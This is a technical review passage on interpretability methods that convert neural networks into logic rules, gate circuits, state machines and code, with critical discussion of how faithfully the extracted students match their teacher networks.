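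Snyder and Vishwanath also used such a circuit to repair a network. The network separated the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 with 100% accuracy on the training images but only 78% on new ones. One part of its circuit served to exclude fours. It did this perfectly in training, but the network still put 45% of new fours in the wrong group. They trained a small replacement for this part and inserted it into the circuit, which reduced the error on fours to 9% and raised overall accuracy to 83%.

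This is good evidence that the part did what they thought it did, because a repair based on a wrong interpretation would probably have failed. The individual tests are still hard to read, because a linear test on an image is a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels rather than a line on a chart, as it is in two dimensions.

### Rules over hidden features

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) converts only one layer of the network. For each class, it selects neurons that are usually more active on that class than on the others. It sets a threshold for each neuron and treats "this neuron is above its threshold" as a 0/1 predicate. Each combination of predicate values that occurs on examples of the class becomes an AND, and the OR of these ANDs is the rule for the class. For instance, the patterns 1111, 1110 and 1101 give three ANDs, whose OR simplifies to "$p_1$ and $p_2$, and at least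 one of $p_3$ and $p_4$". A decision-tree algorithm then shortens the rules.

On four small benchmarks, the rules agreed with the network on 90% to 93% of inputs and averaged between four and eleven ANDs. On the benchmark based on XOR, C5.0, a standard algorithm that grows decision trees greedily, produced a single rule that agreed with the network on 53% of inputs.

The predicates still need an explanation in terms of the input, and this step can reduce accuracy. In an earlier version of *NEUROLOGIC*, rules over hidden neurons classified 89.38% of handwritten-digit test images correctly, compared with 97.64% for the network, and each digit needed more than 1,600 ANDs on average. When simple pixel patterns replaced the neurons, accuracy dropped to 83.44%.

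For a larger image classifier, the same version gives the rule "nose and ears and legs" for the English springer, a breed of dog. The rule fits all 892 images of the breed. But nearly all dogs have a nose, ears and legs, so if the rule picks out this breed, the neurons must respond to something more specific than those words describe. The rest of the network computes these features and remains unconverted.

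Some pipelines advertised as translation use only the network's outputs. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie train a decision tree on those outputs and turn its paths into rules, much as TREPAN did in 1995. They then remove rules that contribute little to the predictions. For breast-cancer diagnosis, four rules reached 92% accuracy, compared with 94% for the network. For diabetes, eight rules reached 73%, compared with 77% for the network.

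Converting the tree into rules is exact, but the tree only approximates the network. Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but don't report it. Based on the accuracies alone, fidelity could be anywhere from 86% to 98% for breast cancer and from 50% to 96% for diabetes. Dropping three of the original 14 breast-cancer rules raised accuracy from 89% to 92%, but that doesn't show that fidelity rose.

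### Turning attention into tables

Transformers are harder to convert because of attention, the mechanism by which each token (a word or piece of a word) gathers information from other tokens. Each layer, or block, has several attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the token gathering information and a key vector for every token it might draw from. The product of a query and a key gives a score, and a higher score means more influence. A table works well for multiplying an activation by a fixed weight, but the query and key both change with the input, and two long vectors have far too many possible combinations to list.

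Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) replace the vectors with short codes in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, a preliminary preprint dated November 2026. They believe they are the first to convert every block of a pretrained attention network into logic. In their circuit, each token carries a discrete state, which changes from block to block, and a lexical code, which depends only on the word piece. Small tables map the state to a query code, and the state and lexical code together to key codes. Other tables give a whole-number score for each pair of codes and for the key's position. With four-bit codes, a table of pairs would have 256 entries, few enough to minimise exactly.

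An ordinary attention head blends many tokens in different proportions, while a head in the circuit either selects a token or ignores it. Li and colleagues tried two ways of selecting:

- **Order selection** keeps every token whose score is within a small margin of the highest. If four tokens score 7, 12, 11 and 3 and the margin is 1, the head selects the tokens with 12 and 11. If a fifth token scores 20, the head selects only that one.
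- **Rule selection** applies a learned logical rule to each token separately. The rule reads the query code, the key code and the token's position, and it learns from a 0/1 version of the teacher's own attention.

Rule selection makes every step before the final vote a logical rule. But it evaluates each token separately, so it can't express "the best match in this tweet", which may be one reason for its lower accuracy.

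After the heads select tokens, counters record facts such as "head 0 selects at least two tokens in state $s$". Each rule is an AND over these facts and the token's current state, and it sets the token's next state. Several rules can lead to the same state. The method derives the rules from tables of observed patterns and leaves their output on all other patterns unconstrained. Because the targets come from a continuous network and contain noise, the method keeps only ANDs with enough support in the data and prefers short ones. In the last block, the facts that hold for one designated token add whole-number votes for each class, and the output is the class with the most votes.

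### Replacing blocks from the output down

Li and colleagues convert the last block first. They choose its input states according to what the circuit above must distinguish, and merge states that the circuit barely distinguishes. Then they fit the block's tables and rules, freeze the result, and retrain the remaining neural blocks to work with it. They repeat this for the next block down until no neural blocks remain. The procedure is named after the Ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced one by one.

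When the conversion works downwards, a lower block doesn't have to distinguish two states if no later gate depends on the difference. This freedom is separate from the one provided by the unseen patterns described above. Retraining also lets the remaining network compensate for errors in the blocks already converted.

The paper proves that the circuit's error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of its blocks and its final vote. A block counts as wrong if, given the intended input states, it makes an error in anything the next block reads. The proof adds up each part's chance of failing, and the same argument covers any stack of circuits with fixed targets between the layers, including one built from the bottom up. The advantage of Li and colleagues' order is that each block has fewer distinctions to get right. They don't report the individual error rates, so the size of that advantage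 is unknown.

Retraining can make the circuit less useful for understanding the original teacher. DistilGPT2, the smaller of the two networks in the experiments, has six blocks, and its first block goes through five rounds of retraining before it is converted. BERT has twelve blocks, and its first block goes through eleven rounds. The lower parts of the circuit therefore imitate a network that has changed to suit the circuit above, and their states may not match anything in the teacher.

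### How closely the circuits match

The task was to label each tweet with one of four emotions, using TweetEval-emotion, a public dataset with 3,257 training tweets and 1,421 test tweets. As a baseline, Li and colleagues fitted a "bag of word pieces" model, which gives each word piece a weight for each emotion and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. They also measured agreement with the teacher on 2,000 tweets from other tasks. The circuit figures are averages over three runs.

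| Model | Test accuracy | Agreement with teacher, test tweets | Agreement with teacher, other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DistilGPT2 (teacher)** | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Order selection | 66.5% | 69.5% | 62.1% |
| Rule selection | 57.4% | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| Bag of word pieces | 64.0% | 65.3% | 42.8% |
| **BERT (teacher)** | 77.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Order selection | 70.0% | 71.1% | 59.1% |
| Rule selection | 63.7% | 64.2% | 48.6% |
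| Bag of word pieces | 64.0% | 65.0% | 46.3% |

Even the better circuits disagree with their teachers on about three in ten test tweets. The word baseline is a list of word weights that is not designed to reproduce the network's computation, yet it comes within about four points of the DistilGPT2 circuit's fidelity and six points of the BERT circuit's. Rule selection brings the circuits closest to consisting entirely of rules, but with it the DistilGPT2 circuit is clearly worse than the baseline in both accuracy and fidelity, and the BERT circuit is about level with it.

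The best evidence that the translation preserves some of the teacher's behavior comes from the 2,000 other tweets, where order selection beats the baseline by 19 points for DistilGPT2 and 13 for BERT. Because these tweets differ from the training data, the teacher and student are less likely to agree merely because both do the task well. Stanton and colleagues' second-student control would show how much of the agreement is specific to this teacher.

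In partly converted networks, accuracy rose while fidelity, or agreement with the teacher, fell. With order selection, replacing the top one to three blocks of DistilGPT2 raised accuracy from 74.7% to between 75.2% and 75.7%, while agreement fell to between 82% and 91%. BERT behaved similarly. The accuracy gains may be due to chance, since they amount to at most about 14 test tweets in a single run, but the loss of agreement is much larger.

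Li and colleagues fit the circuits only on training tweets that the teacher labels correctly, 3,032 for DistilGPT2 and 2,695 for BERT. They argue that a small circuit would otherwise waste capacity on copying mistakes that don't carry over to new tweets. This filtering leaves the circuit with no examples of the teacher's errors, which may be what an auditor cares about most. The paper doesn't report how often the circuits repeat those errors.

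To test this choice, Li and colleagues repeated the conversion once on all the training tweets, using the teacher's labels. With order selection, agreement on test tweets fell from 69.2% to 67.9% for DistilGPT2 and from 70.5% to 70.1% for BERT. On the other 2,000 tweets, it rose by about one point for each network. These differences between single runs are too small to show whether the filter helps or hurts fidelity.

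Exact conversion is again easy if the result doesn't have to be readable. Before building the circuits, Li and colleagues rounded both teachers to 8-bit numbers. They then built an 8-bit multiplier from 240 ANDs and used it for all the multiplications in BERT's attention. The predictions stayed the same on every validation and test tweet. The readable circuits are much smaller because they discard most of what the network computes, and one drawback is that they match the network less closely.

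The circuits may still be useful as fast classifiers. The DistilGPT2 circuit would take one to two microseconds per tweet on an FPGA card, according to an estimate from chip-design software, while the network took at least 0.89 milliseconds on average on a graphics processor. In tests, the exported hardware design reproduced the software circuit exactly, but these tests did not measure how well the circuit matches the teacher.

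### What the rules explain

The paper measures the size of the logic in literals and does not report the number of rules. With order selection, the DistilGPT2 circuit has 240,439 literals, of which only 12,006 are in the rules that change a token's state. At five literals per rule, these would make about 2,400 rules. Almost all the other literals are in the tables that turn states into codes and codes into scores. The final vote can use 2,475 predicates. BERT's circuit is about twice as large, with 476,916 literals and 6,087 predicates in the vote.

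Rule selection halves the DistilGPT2 circuit to 124,172 literals and leaves 281 predicates in the vote, but about 94% of those literals are still in the tables that assign codes. A separate lookup table gives every word piece its starting state and codes at each position, and it takes up 47.5 of the 47.9 megabits in the order-selection circuit. So to work out what a state means, a reader has to look at which word pieces share it and guess what they have in common.

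Li and colleagues trace how the DistilGPT2 circuit classifies the tweet "So exhausted I could cry" followed by a crying-face emoji. The circuit correctly classifies it as sadness, which gets 1,909 more votes than joy. Of the 73 predicates that hold, the strongest is that head 0 in the last block selects a token in a certain state, which adds 127 votes to sadness and subtracts 57 from joy. Here, that token is the end of the emoji.

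The emoji got its state from a rule in the block below. The rule has five conditions, all of which hold here. Two particular heads must each select a token in a state that "cry" shares with "miss" and with fragments of "depression" and "anxiety". Another head must select a token in the emoji's own state, some head must select a word with the same code as "exhausted", and one further head must not select any token in a certain other state.

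A person can follow this reasoning, which is impossible with the network's weights, but the trace covers a small part of the decision. The three strongest predicates contribute 471 votes to the lead over joy, about a quarter of the total. The trace also goes back through only the last two of the six blocks and takes the states produced by the first four as given.

Li and colleagues present the tweet as an example of a relation between words that a bag of word pieces can't express. The circuit does use such a relation, but this tweet doesn't show that it's needed, because "exhausted", "cry" and the emoji each point to sadness. A better example would be a tweet that the circuit and teacher both get right and the word baseline gets wrong.

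The trace also explains the circuit's answer, but the teacher may have reached that answer in another way. Changing "cry" to a neutral word would show whether the teacher's preference for sadness weakens as the circuit's rule predicts. Repeating this over many tweets and rules would test whether the circuit describes the teacher's reasoning or only matches some of its answers.

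## Training a student built from logic gates

One can start with a circuit whose gates are undecided and adjust it until it gives the right answers, rather than translate the units of a finished network. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each number in the network slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work directly on a circuit, because an AND gate can't be changed slightly toward an OR gate. Petersen and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 with differentiable logic gate networks, which blend several gates at every node during training and keep only one at the end.

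### How a node chooses its gate

Each node takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$. There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, counting the two constants and the functions that just copy or negate one input. The node holds an adjustable score $w_k$ for each function $g_k$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the node outputs the weighted average of all 16 functions:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{16} p_k\, g_k(a,b), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{w_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}.$$

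The inputs can be fractions during training, so each function needs a version that accepts them. AND becomes $ab$, OR becomes $a+b-ab$, XOR becomes $a+b-2ab$, and NOT $a$ becomes $1-a$. These formulas give the probability that the gate outputs 1 when its inputs are independent random bits that equal 1 with probabilities $a$ and $b$. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the formulas give the same outputs as the ordinary gates.

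Suppose a node has weights of 0.7 on AND, 0.2 on OR and 0.1 on XOR, and practically nothing on the other 13 functions.

| Inputs $a$, $b$ | AND | OR | XOR | Output in training | Output after discretisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.726 | 1 (the inputs are now 1 and 1) |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The derivative of the output $y$ with respect to a score $w_k$ is $p_k(g_k - y)$. In the first row this is +0.051 for OR, −0.004 for AND and −0.047 for XOR. So if a higher output would reduce the error, gradient descent raises the score of OR, lowers that of XOR and leaves that of AND almost unchanged. Over many examples, one function usually gains most of the probability. Discretisation then replaces the blend with the most probable gate, here AND, and the inputs with 0s and 1s.

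For classification, each gate in the last layer is assigned to one class. The network predicts the class whose gates output the most 1s.

### Learning the wiring and the thresholds

In the original design, each node receives two randomly chosen signals, and training can't change which ones. The network's inputs must also already be bits. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) makes both the choice of signals and the conversion of inputs to bits trainable.

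The method replaces a hard test such as "age over 40" with a smooth curve, $1/(1+e^{-s(x-b)})$, where $x$ is the measurement scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $b$ is the threshold and $s$ sets the steepness. With $b = 0.5$ and $x = 0.6$, the test outputs 0.55 at the starting steepness of $s = 2$. At $s = 50$ it outputs 0.99, close to the 1 that a hard test would give. Each measurement feeds four or six such tests, and training adjusts their thresholds. Some thresholds end up below 0 or above 1. Those tests always give the same answer, so they are removed from the final circuit, along with any measurement that no other test uses.

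The wiring is learned in the same way as the gates. Each of a node's two inputs starts as a softmax-weighted blend of candidate signals from the layer below, and only the connection with the largest weight is kept in the end. Yue and Jha alternate between training the gates and thresholds with the wiring fixed and training the wiring with the gates fixed. They found that training worked best when each node had only eight of the 16 functions to choose from and each input had eight randomly chosen candidates. A symbolic algebra program then simplifies the finished circuit.

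On 20 tabular datasets, most of them medical or commercial, these networks had the best average accuracy rank of eight methods (2.3, against 4.2 for ordinary neural networks and 6.1 for decision trees). They did badly at recognising letters, with 69.1% accuracy against 94.7% for the neural network. A logic network needed between about 100 and 1,300 stored numbers, and a tree between 5 and about 100. On data like this, learned circuits are more accurate than learned trees but larger, even though some functions have small circuits and no small trees.

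### Distilling a network into gates

Yue and Jha trained on labels alone. Suh and Jha left the student's design unchanged but added a teacher, an ordinary network with hidden layers of 128 units. They hoped the teacher would help with the weak training signal, a known problem for logic networks. A teacher supplies a probability for every class, while a label gives only the correct class.

A teacher that is 99% sure of its answer conveys little more than the label does, so they soften its output first. Suppose the teacher's raw scores for three classes are 4, 2 and 0. The usual softmax turns these into probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of $T = 4$ first gives 51%, 31% and 19%, which shows much more clearly that the second class was the runner-up. The student's vote counts go through the same softening, after a division that puts them on a suitable scale.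 The student then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(p^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p^{\text{student}}) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}(\text{student}, \text{true label}).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two softened distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the student gives the true class a low probability. A higher temperature shrinks the gradient of the first term, and the factor $T^2$ compensates. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs when the weight $\alpha$ is 1 and only on the true labels when it is 0.

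The second term is a drawback for someone who wants an explanation of the teacher, because it rewards the student for disagreeing wherever the teacher is wrong. Suh and Jha also choose $\alpha$ and $T$ by accuracy, so the procedure favours the student that best predicts the labels, whether or not it resembles the teacher.

They tried four variants on 20 tabular datasets. One searches for $\alpha$, $T$ and the size of the student together. Another keeps the size fixed and tries 25 combinations of $\alpha$ and $T$. The third uses the teacher only while training the gates, and the fourth only while training the wiring. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

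| Dataset | Teacher | Student without teacher | Best distilled student | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 79.3% | 59.4% | 74.9% | +15.6 |
| Cirrhosis | 58.8% | 45.6% | 54.0% | +8.4 |
| Heart | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% | +6.9 |
| EyeMovements | 56.7% | 55.2% | 58.7% | +3.5 |
| Letter | 97.0% | 72.6% | 75.5% | +2.8 |
| PDAC (pancreatic cancer) | 83.7% | 56.4% | 56.8% | +0.4 |
| Mushroom | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
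| Stroke | 94.9% | 77.3% | 75.4% | −1.9 |

The best variant outperformed the undistilled student on 17 of the 20 datasets. The undistilled student already scored 100% on Mushroom and the kidney-disease dataset, and on Stroke every variant did worse than it.

These gains are inflated because they come from picking the best of four variants on each dataset after seeing the test results. Averaged over all 20 datasets, using the teacher for the gates alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, using it for the wiring alone made no difference, and the joint search added 0.2 points. Trying the 25 combinations added 0.9 points, but the average gain falls to 0.2 without the Liver dataset.

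The Liver result starts from a low baseline. Yue and Jha's networks, trained without a teacher, averaged 66.5% on Liver, and one reached 72.5%. On Cirrhosis they averaged 54.0%, the same as Suh and Jha's best distilled student. The two experiments may differ in their data splits and settings, but much of the two largest gains probably reflects unlucky baselines. The values of $\alpha$ and $T$ that worked followed no pattern, which is also consistent with substantial noise.

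Speed is a more convincing benefit. On a larger dataset of incomes, the usual search over student designs took 13 hours and reached 82.64%. With a teacher, Suh and Jha skipped the search, used an arbitrary large design and reached 82.60% in three hours. This is only one example with one random seed.

### Whether the student matches its teacher

Suh and Jha don't report fidelity, though they could have measured it simply by comparing the two models' answers on the test set. The accuracy gap between teacher and student still limits how high fidelity can be. With every class weighted equally, the best Letter student can agree with its teacher on at most 78.5% of inputs, and the best PDAC student on at most 73.1%.

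On Heart and EyeMovements, the distilled student beat its teacher. Suh and Jha conclude that the teacher's soft outputs don't only pass on its decisions but also partly serve as a better training signal. On Heart, which has two classes, fidelity could be anywhere from 70.4% to 97.2%.

The students are much smaller than their teachers. Suh and Jha count the basic gates needed to run each model, including those that compare 16-bit numbers with thresholds. The teachers need between 7 and 94 million gates, while most students need a few thousand. Distillation made the circuit larger on some datasets (from 1,900 to 3,700 gates on Compas, a dataset of criminal records) and smaller on others (from 5,000 to 3,600 on Diabetes).

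The number of whole operations measures readability better, because a reader would treat a comparison such as "AST at most 55" as one step. The most accurate student on each dataset uses between 23 and 1,818 operations, and on half the datasets it uses fewer than 100.

The hepatitis C student uses four of 12 measurements and is right 93.6% of the time. For one patient with the disease, it counts eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy". Suh and Jha trace the votes for disease back to a high level of one enzyme (ALP above 40.62) and low levels of two others (AST at most 55.09 and GGT at most 36.22). Anyone can check this trace by hand, but it leaves out the seven votes for "healthy", and changing one vote would have reversed the decision. Doctors usually take high AST and GGT as signs of liver damage, so a doctor would have good reason to ask why low values count towards disease here.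 The trace can't show whether the teacher also treats low values this way.

### Gradients fade with depth

A deeper circuit can combine more inputs and reuse more intermediate results, but deep logic networks are hard to train. Gradient descent adjusts the early layers using a signal passed back from the output, and each layer of blended gates weakens that signal. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 40-layer network the signal shrank to about $10^{-34}$, or by roughly a factor of seven per layer.

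They trace much of the problem to redundant scores. The list of 16 functions includes the negation of each one. A node that is half AND and half NOT-AND outputs $\tfrac12 ab + \tfrac12(1-ab) = \tfrac12$ for any inputs, so no signal passes through it. Random starting scores put every node fairly close to such cancellation.

Their remedy replaces the 16 scores with four numbers, one for each row of the gate's truth table:

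$$y = (1-a)(1-b)\,\omega_{00} + (1-a)b\,\omega_{01} + a(1-b)\,\omega_{10} + ab\,\omega_{11}.$$

Four numbers between 0 and 1 are enough to describe all 16 gates, because each gate outputs either 0 or 1 in each of the four rows of its truth table. The signal still fades to $10^{-16}$ over 40 layers if the starting values are random. Rüttgers and colleagues therefore also start each node close to the function that copies its first input, an idea from earlier work by Petersen and colleagues. Signals can then pass through all the layers at the start of training, and training gradually turns the copying nodes into useful gates.

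On CIFAR-100, a very deep network of the old kind levelled off at about 28% accuracy after 222,000 steps, while the new version passed that accuracy after 26,000. Adding layers to the new version no longer hurts accuracy, but it doesn't improve it much either.

### The discretisation gap

People read the circuit with hard gates, which can behave differently from the blended network that learned the task. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the discretisation gap. In a distilled student, this gap can also reduce fidelity to the teacher, because training compares the teacher with a student that is still partly blended.

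Rüttgers and colleagues give an example of a single node that goes wrong, with weights of 0.4 on "copy $a$", 0.3 on "copy $b$" and 0.3 on OR.

| $a$, $b$ | Blended output | Most probable gate (copy $a$) | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The node behaves most like OR, but the usual rule picks "copy $a$", which gets the second row wrong. This happens because the weight is divided among three functions that agree on some rows. The four-number version stores one number per row instead, and rounding each to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives OR.

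Choosing the closest gate at every node still doesn't guarantee a good circuit. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) proves that a blended network can be perfect, with every node almost certain of its gate, and still lose a fixed amount of performance at discretisation. The proof relies on small uncertainties adding up across many nodes. Suppose 1,000 nodes each put 99% of their weight on the constant 0 and 1% on the constant 1, and the network outputs their sum. The blended sum is 10, so the network is perfect if the right answer is 10, but picking the most probable gate at every node gives 0. Setting ten nodes to 1 would give the right answer, but you can't tell which ten to choose by looking at each node's weights separately.

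Most remedies expose the network to hard gates before training ends. One from 2025 adds random noise to the gate scores. Another, from 2026, computes the output with hard gates but passes the training signal back as if the gates were soft. Yue and Jha had already used a version of this second method, and they report that their small tabular networks usually lose little accuracy when discretised.

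Gerlach compared several ways of fixing gates during training on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. For one small design, discretising only at the end gave 64.6% accuracy. Fixing each gate once the estimated effect on the network's error was favourable gave 66.3%, no better than the 66.4% from fixing every gate at once two-thirds of the way through training. A gate's certainty poorly predicted how much damage fixing it would do, and a rule that fixed gates once their certainty settled reached only 64.1%.

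Gerlach and Rüttgers each measured accuracy on labels. Nobody in this line of work has reported how much fidelity to its teacher a student loses at the same step.

### Many classes and large images

Tabular datasets have at most a few dozen measurements and usually two or three classes. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests how far gate networks can scale beyond that. Its networks have six layers of 64,000 gates or more and are again trained on labels, not on a teacher's outputs.

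Gate networks can match or beat ordinary neural networks even when there are many classes. On artificial data, where 5 to 40 of the 784 bits were fixed for each class and the rest were random, a network with 256,000 gates per layer beat an ordinary neural network even with 2,000 classes. On a mixture of handwritten characters and pictures of clothes with 67 classes, the smaller gate network scored 83.4% and the neural network 83.5%. That result depended on the temperature, a setting that divides the vote counts during training. At a tenth of the best value tested, accuracy fell to 56.8%.

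Photographs were much harder. On ImageNet-32, a set of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the gate network came close to the neural network with up to 100 classes, but no version matched it with more classes. Doubling the layers to 512,000 gates made no significant difference.

Brändle and colleagues suspect that one cause is the two-input limit. After six layers, a gate can depend on at most $2^6 = 64$ input bits, which is less than 1% of the 9,216 bits in each photograph. Adding up votes lets a class use many regions of the picture, but no single gate can combine more than 64 bits. A gate that depends on the whole picture needs at least 14 layers, and at that depth fading gradients become a problem. The random wiring in these networks probably adds to the difficulty, because neighbouring pixels rarely feed into the same gate.

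Networks that apply the same small tree of gates to every patch of an image do better. Rüttgers and colleagues cite one by Petersen and colleagues that reaches 85% on CIFAR-10 with just under 29 million gates. Park, Lee and colleagues found in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) that widening such networks can make their trees more alike. For each pair of trees in a layer, they counted the truth-table rows on which matching gates differ. When the first layer grew from 128 trees to 512, the average difference between two trees fell from 3.05 rows to 1.86, and accuracy levelled off.

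This measure ignores the wiring, so two trees with the same gates but different inputs count as identical, and it may overstate the redundancy. Still, accuracy improved when Park and colleagues divided the trees into groups and added a small circuit that picks one group for each input. A reader then has to understand that circuit too.

For a sense of scale, suppose someone could take in one gate or operation every second without a break:

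| Student | Size | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C (Suh and Jha) | 22 operations, made of 2,300 gates | 22 seconds by operation, 38 minutes by gate |
| PDAC, best student (Suh and Jha) | 1,818 operations, made of 117,300 gates | 30 minutes by operation, 33 hours by gate |
| 67 classes of small images (Brändle and colleagues) | 384,000 gates before simplification | 4 days |
| CIFAR-10 at 85% (Petersen and colleagues) | just under 29 million gates | 11 months |

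Reading a gate is much easier than understanding what it contributes. Only user studies can show how large a circuit people can follow, but the circuits trained on photographs are thousands of times too large for anyone to read as a whole. These circuits are useful as fast hardware but hardly better than the network's weights as explanations.

### Neural DNF models

Neural DNF models are a more restricted class of student, with one layer of nodes that act like ANDs and one layer of nodes that act like ORs rather than a deep stack of gates. The finished student is therefore a list of rules. These models usually learn from labels, but they could learn from a teacher's answers instead.

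Both layers use ordinary weighted sums, with true coded as +1 and false as −1. What makes a node an AND is its bias, the constant added to the sum. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the bias of an AND node is

$$\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|.$$

An AND node with three weights of 1 has a bias of −2. The total is 1 when all three inputs are true and −1 when exactly one is false, so it is positive only if all are true. An OR node with the same weights has a bias of 2. A negative weight negates its input, and a weight of zero drops the input from the rule.

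The usual way to turn a trained model into rules is to delete every weight smaller than a cutoff and treat the remaining weights as equal. This often reduces accuracy. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) shows that some of this loss occurs because a single node can hold several rules tangled together.

An AND node with weights of 6, 2 and 2 on inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ has a bias of $6 - 10 = -4$.

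| Inputs | Total | Node's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 6 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 6 | true |
| $a$ and one other true | 6 + 2 − 2 − 4 = 2 | true |
| Only $a$ true | 6 − 2 − 2 − 4 = −2 | false |
| $a$ false, $b$ and $c$ true | −6 + 2 + 2 − 4 = −6 | false |

So the node computes "$a$, and at least one of $b$ and $c$", which is not a single AND, and no cutoff gives the right rule. A cutoff below 2 gives "$a$ AND $b$ AND $c$", which is wrong on two of the eight possible inputs. A cutoff between 2 and 6 gives "$a$", which is wrong on one.

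The proposed fix splits such a node into smaller ones before the translation. In this example, it would produce two nodes, "$a$ AND $b$" and "$a$ AND $c$", which the OR layer combines into what the original node computed. In the paper's experiments, the rules obtained this way stayed compact and performed closer to the trained model than rules from the cutoff alone.

Splitting works well when a node combines only a few rules, but one node can combine a great many. For example, a node with a weight of 21 on $a$ and a weight of 1 on each of 20 other inputs can compute "$a$, and at least ten of the other 20". Splitting it exactly takes 184,756 rules, one AND for each way of choosing ten inputs from the 20.

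## Recovering state machines and Python code from small networks

A circuit or list of rules has a fixed number of inputs, but many teachers read sequences of any length. A recurrent network does this by reading one symbol at a time and updating a vector, its hidden state, which is its only memory of what came before. A finite-state machine works the same way, except that its memory is one entry from a finite list of states. If a small list of states can replace the vector, the student keeps the teacher's overall structure. If the states also follow a pattern, a short program can replace the list.

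### Finding the states

The obvious approach is to divide the space of hidden vectors into regions and treat each region as a state. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each coordinate's range into equal intervals. With 50 coordinates, even two intervals each give $2^{50}$ regions, or about $10^{15}$. Other methods cluster the hidden vectors that occur on sample inputs. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) describes one such method by Hou and Zhou. In both approaches, the regions stay fixed once extraction begins. If one region contains two vectors that later lead to different answers, the machine will be wrong, and the method cannot correct it.

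Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, start from Angluin's L\* algorithm but don't rely on random strings for the counterexamples. They find them instead by comparing the machine that L\* proposes with a rough map of the network's hidden vectors. They feed the same strings to both, and two things can go wrong:

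- The network and the machine give different answers on a string. That string is a counterexample, and L\* uses it to improve the machine.
- Two strings reach the same region of the map but different states of the machine. Some continuation must then separate the two states, so the method adds it to both strings and runs the network. If the network contradicts the machine, L\* gets a counterexample. If the network agrees with the machine, the region was too coarse, and the method splits it.

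Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement with the network, but the method can still stop too early. In the earlier example with multiples of three, the first machine that L\* proposes sends 1 and 11 to the same state. If the map also puts their hidden vectors in the same region, the search finds no conflict. It has already explored that region, so it never tries 111, where the machine is wrong. To make this less likely, the first split cuts the space along about ten coordinates at once, which can create a thousand regions. Each later split adds only one region.

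The method works well when a small machine exists for the language. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on seven standard test languages, whose machines have at most five states, and recovered each machine in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on languages from randomly generated machines and allowed 30 seconds per extraction. In 36 cases, the extracted machine recognized exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one case, the method accepted a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

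For nine of those networks, the target had ten states and three input letters. Eight of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. Average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on random strings of 1,000 letters, much longer than those used in training. On the same networks, Omlin and Giles's method had not finished after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

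### Counting and badly learned rules

A finite-state machine cannot check whether parentheses balance at every nesting depth, because it needs a separate state for each possible number of open parentheses. Handling nesting up to depth 8 takes ten states, including one for strings that have already failed, and each additional level takes one more. A program needs only one integer variable, which goes up at each opening parenthesis and down at each closing one.

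Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on strings with parentheses nested up to 11 deep. Each machine that L\* proposed was correct to some depth, and each counterexample raised the depth by one. After 400 seconds the machines handled depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When the counterexamples came from random strings instead, the machines reached only depth 2 or 3, and agreement was 87% and 94%. The high agreement depends on the inputs, because a machine that tracks nesting only to depth 8 will fail on a test set with deeper nesting.

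The extraction also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistakes in 400 seconds.

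The method never found a useful machine for the email network. After about three minutes, L\* proposed one with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small machine to represent. They report that this happens often with networks that look perfect on a test set. Extraction still helps an auditor here by showing that the network hasn't learned the intended rule, but it doesn't produce a readable student.

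### From states to Python

A state machine with thousands of states is as hard to read as a network. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) look for formulas that describe the whole transition table. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), turns a small recurrent network into Python without a human inspecting the network.

MIPS first trains its own teacher, the smallest recurrent network it can find that gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 samples. It tries five random starts for each network size. A hidden state of a single number was enough for 16 of the 62 benchmark tasks, and the most any task needed was 81 numbers.

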